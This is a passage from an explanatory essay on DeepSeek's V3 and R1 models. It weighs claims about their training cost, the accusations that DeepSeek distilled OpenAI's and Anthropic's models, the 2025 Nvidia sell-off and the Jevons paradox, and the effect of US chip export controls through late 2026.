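so a company training such a model could expect to pay an eighth of what the American models had cost a year earlier. Eight times $5.6 million is about $45 million. If Sonnet cost that much, V3 was exactly on trend. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was only about five times cheaper and had fallen short of it. Amodei's verdict was "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

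The calculation is sound, but it depends on two guesses and a cost that Amodei would not state exactly, and his company competes with DeepSeek. The assumed annual rate of algorithmic progress matters most. In 2020 his team had put it at only 1.68-fold, which would predict a saving of little more than threefold and make V3 look like a breakthrough. He believed that progress had sped up considerably since then, and later research supports him. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms were becoming about six times more efficient each year. Using six instead of four in Amodei's calculation predicts a twelvefold saving, which makes V3 look even more ordinary. Epoch AI, which does not sell models, also judged that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American labs in efficiency.

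The trend continues only if people keep finding savings, though, and Amodei called DeepSeek's innovations "genuine and impressive". He also thought it geopolitically significant that, for the first time, a Chinese company had demonstrated the expected fall in cost before anyone else.

One reply to Amodei was that he had undersold DeepSeek by leaving out R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason without any worked solutions. He had called R1 much less interesting than V3 and said it essentially replicated o1. Some researchers considered R1-Zero more important than R1 itself, and the results give them some support. R1-Zero outscored the finished R1 on graduate-level science questions (75.8% to 71.5%) and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (88.1% to 78.8%). Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told *Nature* that almost all the work on reinforcement learning for language models in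 2025 might have drawn on R1 in some way. The objection doesn't affect Amodei's calculations about V3, but he did judge DeepSeek's contribution too much by its cost. Outsiders can't tell whether R1-Zero was news to OpenAI or Anthropic, because neither had published its own method.

### Did DeepSeek copy OpenAI's models?

In late January 2025, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek. If DeepSeek trained R1 on the answers of OpenAI's models, it could have got a better model with less computing, and its low training bill would partly reflect work OpenAI had already done.

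The accusation was technically plausible, since DeepSeek's own small models had shown how well distillation works, but OpenAI released no evidence the public could check. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft's security researchers had seen people they believed were linked to DeepSeek take large amounts of data through OpenAI's paid service in the autumn of 2024. Patel and colleagues also thought some of DeepSeek's data seemed to come from OpenAI's models, while Amodei declined to take a position. Users had noticed that V3 sometimes called itself ChatGPT, but a model can pick that up from ChatGPT answers posted on the web.

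DeepSeek gave much the same explanation in the revised R1 paper. Its researchers wrote that they had trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model might have learned from those models indirectly. They said they had not deliberately added such text in the last phase of this training. They also told the paper's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

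This denial is fairly specific about web pages and reasoning examples, but it does not cover R1's 200,000 everyday examples, such as writing and translation. DeepSeek took some of these from V3's fine-tuning data. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes another statement by the company, that it also buys data from outside suppliers under contract. DeepSeek has not published the data.

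The scientists who examined the paper were mostly satisfied. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI platform Hugging Face who refereed the paper, said he couldn't be completely sure that DeepSeek had not used OpenAI's examples. But other labs had tried to reproduce the method, and their results suggested that it could work without those examples. Sun, who was not named as a referee, found the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication".

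The US House select committee on China concluded in April 2025 that DeepSeek had very probably used unlawful distillation, and OpenAI repeated its complaint to the committee in February 2026. That same month, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed about 150,000 of these exchanges to DeepSeek. Anthropic's accusation was far more detailed than OpenAI's had been a year earlier, but it came from a competitor, and because it concerned Claude, it is weak evidence about R1.

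People who said DeepSeek had stolen its success were often claiming that it broke OpenAI's terms, that it could not have built R1 without American models, and that it had no real method of its own. The evidence for each claim is quite different.

OpenAI's terms of service forbid customers to use its models' answers to build competing models. DeepSeek may have broken these terms in building R1, but this is unproven. It depends on who controlled particular accounts and what they did with the answers. OpenAI may have records that would settle the question, but it has not published any. Collecting ChatGPT's answers from public web pages does not by itself make anyone a customer bound by the terms.

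Some dependence on American models is almost certain, because DeepSeek's own account allows for it. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who refereed the paper, explained that reinforcement learning needs a base model that already guesses well, as V3 did. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* points out that the OpenAI answers in V3's training text may be one reason it guessed well. Measuring how much they helped would require retraining V3 without them. Any company that trains on the recent web has the same problem, including DeepSeek's American rivals.

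The claim that DeepSeek had no method of its own is the weakest. OpenAI showed o1's users its final answers but hid the full reasoning behind them, so DeepSeek could not simply have copied that reasoning from the product. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version in *Nature*, that they deliberately left worked solutions out of R1-Zero's training because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried. The technique of scoring a group of attempts against one another came from DeepSeek's own earlier work. OpenAI had shown that a reasoning model was possible, which helps anyone deciding what to attempt, but DeepSeek had to work out how to build one, and it then published its method.

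## Did cheap training make chips and export controls matter less?

The investors who sold Nvidia's shares on 27 January 2025 and the commentators who declared American export controls a failure both reasoned that computing power must matter less than people had thought, because DeepSeek had made a very good model with little of it. Investors concluded that Nvidia would sell less, and critics of the controls concluded that China could do without what Washington was withholding. Both conclusions depend on whether companies that save computing power buy fewer chips or use the same chips to build better models and serve more people.

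### The fall in Nvidia's shares

Nvidia's shares fell about 17% that Monday, the largest one-day loss of market value by any company up to then. The NASDAQ index fell more than 3%, according to Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025). Companies such as Amazon and Meta were spending billions on data centres because they believed the best AI would need enormous numbers of chips. If DeepSeek could come close to the best AI with about 2,000 slower chips, those companies might cancel some of their orders.

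The timing is harder to explain, because V3's cost had been public for a month. Amodei, whose company had noticed V3 when it came out, called the fall "baffling". Kevin Xu told ChinaTalk that the R1 paper "just sat there" until Trump announced Stargate. People then had a $500 billion plan to compare with a $6 million model. Amodei suspected that R1 also attracted attention because it showed users its reasoning, which o1 did not. Both explanations are plausible, but neither involves new information about how many chips the world would need.

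R1 gave investors one new reason to worry, because a free model about as good as o1 threatened the profits of companies like OpenAI. A company that expects to earn less from AI may buy fewer chips, no matter how much computing its models need.

### The Jevons paradox

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, answered the sellers by invoking the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently raises total consumption of it. The economist William Stanley Jevons described it in 1865. Better steam engines burned less coal for the same work, so steam power became worth using in many more places, and Britain burned more coal than before. Nadella expected AI use to soar in the same way as it became cheaper.

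Cheaper AI does not guarantee this. Spending is price times quantity, so if the price of an AI model's answer falls tenfold, total spending rises only if people buy more than ten times as many answers. Economists measure how strongly buyers respond with the price elasticity of demand, written here as e. If e is the same at every price, cutting the price to a tenth multiplies use by 10^e and multiplies spending by

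10^e / 10 = 10^(e − 1).

| Elasticity | Use after a tenfold price cut | Spending after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | 0.32 times as much |
| 1 | 10 times as much | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 32 times as much | 3.2 times as much |

If each answer takes a tenth of the chip time, Nvidia will sell more chips only if people want more than ten times as many answers. With a price elasticity of demand of 1.5, demand for answers would grow by more than that and Nadella was right, while with an elasticity of 0.5 it would grow by less and the investors who sold were right.

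In January 2025, nobody knew how much demand for AI would rise as its price fell, though there were reasons to think it would rise a lot. Models like R1 write long reasoning, which takes extra chip time. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, pointed out that these models do better with more computing power, both in training and when answering.

Amodei argued that cheaper training would not lead AI labs to spend less on it. In his illustration, a $10 million model solves 40% of important coding tasks and a $100 million model solves 60%. An idea that doubles efficiency cuts those costs to $5 million and $50 million, but he thought a lab with $100 million would still spend all of it because a more capable model was worth so much. The record supports him. AI companies bought more and more chips during twelve years in which, Lin and Heim wrote, better algorithms halved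 the computing needed for a given performance roughly every eight months. That makes about 18 halvings, or a reduction of about 262,000-fold.

Spending on AI computing has kept growing since the DeepSeek sell-off. Nvidia's data-centre sales were $35.6 billion in the quarter that ended on 26 January 2025, the day before the sell-off. For the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia reported $107.6 billion, up 110% from a year earlier. Hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest data centres, accounted for $60.1 billion of that, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Anthropic's computing bill has grown even faster. The company spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Epoch AI's Josh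 You.

The investors who expected cheap training to shrink Nvidia's sales were therefore wrong, at least over these two years. But the growth alone doesn't establish the Jevons paradox, which requires that efficiency caused it. AI also became much more capable, and companies would have wanted more of it even at the old price. Some of the spending is based on expected future demand. Some of it reflects Nvidia's prices rather than the number of chips, since Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports a profit of $65.3 billion on total revenue of $115.8 billion. Showing that the paradox held would require estimating how many chips companies would have bought if training and running models had stayed as expensive as in 2024.

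### Did the export controls backfire?

Brookings published a case against the controls two days after the sell-off. It argued that American labs had so much computing power that they felt little pressure to use it efficiently, while Chinese engineers, who could not simply add more advanced chips, found ways to train good models with fewer. It predicted that China would eventually make leading chips of its own and then have both the hardware and the efficient methods. Meanwhile, it said, American companies were losing sales. Brookings also pointed to a thriving black market in restricted chips and the ease of renting them in other countries.

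Kaiser Kuo, who hosts a podcast about China, argued in a talk published by Sinica Podcast (2025) that export controls had given Chinese engineers, and the people who finance them, a strong reason to build what they could no longer buy. He bet that within a decade Americans would look back on "a feckless policy that forced the frog to leap". It also worried him that the controls had helped convince leaders in Beijing that the United States meant to keep China down permanently. He admitted that it was still unclear how much the controls had slowed China.

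Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, questioned the claim that scarcity helps. If having fewer chips is an advantage, he asked in Schneider's *DeepSeek and the Future of AI Competition with Miles Brundage* (2025), why not take away the American companies' chips as well? Lin and Heim similarly observed that companies with little computing power were not leading AI. Every lab tries to be efficient, and a lab with more chips can test more ideas and apply the good ones, including DeepSeek's, on a larger scale.

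Brundage's question is a good answer to the claim that scarcity helped DeepSeek overall, but it doesn't refute the more modest claim that scarcity made DeepSeek more efficient, which Brundage himself accepted. DeepSeek's engineers did a great deal of work to get around the H800's links, which Nvidia had slowed because of the controls. Brundage's question also doesn't address most of Kuo's argument about Chinese chipmaking. Brundage allowed that China might have put more money into its own chips because of the controls, but said he wasn't sure.

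On that point the evidence from early 2025 favoured the controls, though Kuo's bet has about eight years left. Lin and Heim reported that Huawei's 2022 AI chip, the Ascend 910B, was only 1.2 times as good as its predecessor, while leading companies were tripling performance with each generation. Huawei had also depended on foreign manufacturing. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had made it at least hundreds of thousands of restricted AI chip dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing.

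### How DeepSeek got its chips

DeepSeek still had access to good chips when it trained V3 and R1, despite the export controls. Its parent fund had bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100s before the controls began. The October 2022 rules restricted only chips that were fast at both calculating and exchanging data, so they did not cover the H800. Lin and Heim wrote that the Commerce Department realised its mistake within a month but took a year to correct it.

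| Chip | American rules up to January 2025 | How DeepSeek could have got it |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | Restricted from October 2022 | Bought earlier |
| H800 | Restricted from October 2023 | Bought earlier |
| H20 | Still allowed | Bought legally |
| H100 | Restricted since its release | Smuggled, or rented abroad |

Lin and Heim concluded that R1 was a poor test of export controls because the controls take effect slowly. A company can train on its old chips for years, and the shortage hurts it only when its rivals move to newer ones. If the Commerce Department had got the rule right in 2022, DeepSeek might have had to train on H20s, which have 6.7 times less computing power than H100s.

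DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Brundage quoted this remark in defence of the controls, and Lin and Heim quoted a similar one. Liang had a motive for saying it, since he wanted more chips, but critics who call the controls useless have to explain why he wanted them. Xu told ChinaTalk that Chinese labs would have got much further without the controls. Schneider added that China also had a surplus of chips in odd places, including local governments, so part of the shortage may have come from poor distribution.

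Defenders of the controls disagreed about how much chip shortages had driven DeepSeek's innovation. Amodei thought that DeepSeek was "not substantially more resource-constrained than US AI companies" and that the controls were not the main reason it had innovated, which would make R1 weak evidence of how they affect a company that is really short of chips. Brundage thought that shortages had forced DeepSeek to find savings sooner, which would mean that the controls were already having an effect, partly by making a Chinese company more efficient. Both could be partly right if DeepSeek had enough chips for V3 and R1 but not for whatever it wanted to build next.

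The main uncertainty, which no public evidence settles, is whether DeepSeek had H100s and, if so, how it got them. The outside estimate of DeepSeek's chips included about 10,000 H100s, and Amodei inferred that any it had must have been smuggled. But the estimate might be wrong, or DeepSeek might have rented them in another country, which the rules at the time did not clearly prohibit. Nvidia said that DeepSeek's work fully complied with the controls. DeepSeek's papers mention only H800s and A100s, so any smuggled chips may have been used for experiments but not for the final training runs.

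### Amodei's case for controls

Amodei based his case for export controls on the AI he expected to follow R1. He thought AI better than almost all people at almost everything would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that making it would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. In his view, American companies would have those chips. If China had them too, it could put more of its talent and money into military uses of AI and might take a commanding lead. Otherwise, the United States and its allies would have such AI to themselves for a while and could use it to build still better AI, perhaps making their lead last. He concluded that only well-enforced controls could keep China from getting the chips.

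This argument still holds even though DeepSeek turned out to have tens of thousands of chips. Amodei said he had never thought the controls could stop purchases on that scale. A country can hide $1 billion of trade, he said, but would struggle to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion. A million chips are also physically difficult to smuggle. He saw DeepSeek's mix of old, weakened and possibly smuggled chips as a sign that the controls were working, since without them it would presumably have bought only H100s.

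The argument is weaker on other points. It depends on China being unable to steal the finished model, although a thief would still need many chips to run many copies of it. It also depends on an American lead being safer for everyone, but Kuo feared that trying to secure one would make Beijing more likely to miscalculate. Amodei's forecast about money has held up well, since Anthropic was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year by autumn 2026.

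### Chip policy since 2025

Brundage had worried that Nvidia would use DeepSeek's success to argue for looser rules, while Lin, Heim and Amodei wanted the government to restrict the H20 as well. Over the next year Washington both tightened and loosened the rules. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for H20 sales to China, which stopped them. In May it scrapped Biden's plan to regulate where advanced chips went worldwide, which Lin and Heim had hoped would reduce smuggling and Chinese use of foreign data centres. In July it agreed to let H20 sales resume, and in August it arranged to take 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 and has more memory, whereas the H20 has about a seventh of the H100's computing speed.

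These reversals make it difficult to judge the controls by their results, because the policy kept changing. Beijing also discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20 once Washington allowed its sale. By November 2026 Nvidia was assuming no revenue from sales of data-centre computing chips to China in its next quarter.

Chinese companies could also use Nvidia's chips by renting them in other countries. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, told Congress that controls on physical exports did not cover such rentals. The Commerce Department announced a rule against them on 16 November 2026, almost two years after Brookings had identified remote access as a weakness of the controls. Overseas data centres that serve companies from China and several other countries must now identify who is using their chips, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect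 access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). The rule also adds licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a higher risk of diversion. Tang reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies Chinese firms with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

The best evidence that chips still matter to Chinese developers is the delay expected when they lose access to them. Moonshot, which made Kimi K3, usually leaves about six months between major releases. People familiar with the company expect a year or more if it loses its overseas computing altogether, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but may now not release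 it until 2027. These are forecasts from unnamed people, and American companies' efforts to stop distillation had already helped to delay GLM-5.5. Still, if Chinese chips were an adequate substitute, losing access to Nvidia's should not double the time Moonshot needs between releases.

The same report contains some support for Brookings. While GLM-5.5 was late, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large. Scarcity may well have encouraged that work, but Z.ai was still trying to finish the larger GLM-5.5.

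### Algorithms and computing power

In December 2026 Anthropic published figures that appear to support the January 2025 inference. Kaplan disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that were the most capable of their time. He credited rapid progress in algorithms. That threshold is only about 30 times what DeepSeek used for V3. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) noted that the largest models may have used more, since Kaplan's statement covers only "most" of them.

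AI models can become more capable without a better base model. Three older Claude models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, were almost equally good at predicting text after their initial training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general ability, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Most of the difference came from later training, particularly reinforcement learning.

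However, the final training run is a small part of Anthropic's costs too. At V3's cost per operation, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $170 million, less than 2% of the company's computing bill for the third quarter of 2026. The comparison is rough because Anthropic uses different chips and pays different prices, but no plausible correction would close the gap. The rest of the bill includes the experiments that produce better algorithms, so a company short of chips can copy published algorithms but will find fewer new ones.

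Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, similarly said that computing power remained an important basis for AI research but that the size of a single training run was a poor guide to what a model could do, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also expected progress to speed up as AI took over more of the work on algorithms, even if training runs did not grow much. Anthropic once considered 10^26 operations a reasonable starting point for regulation and now recommends 10^25, but DeepSeek-V3 would have fallen below both thresholds.
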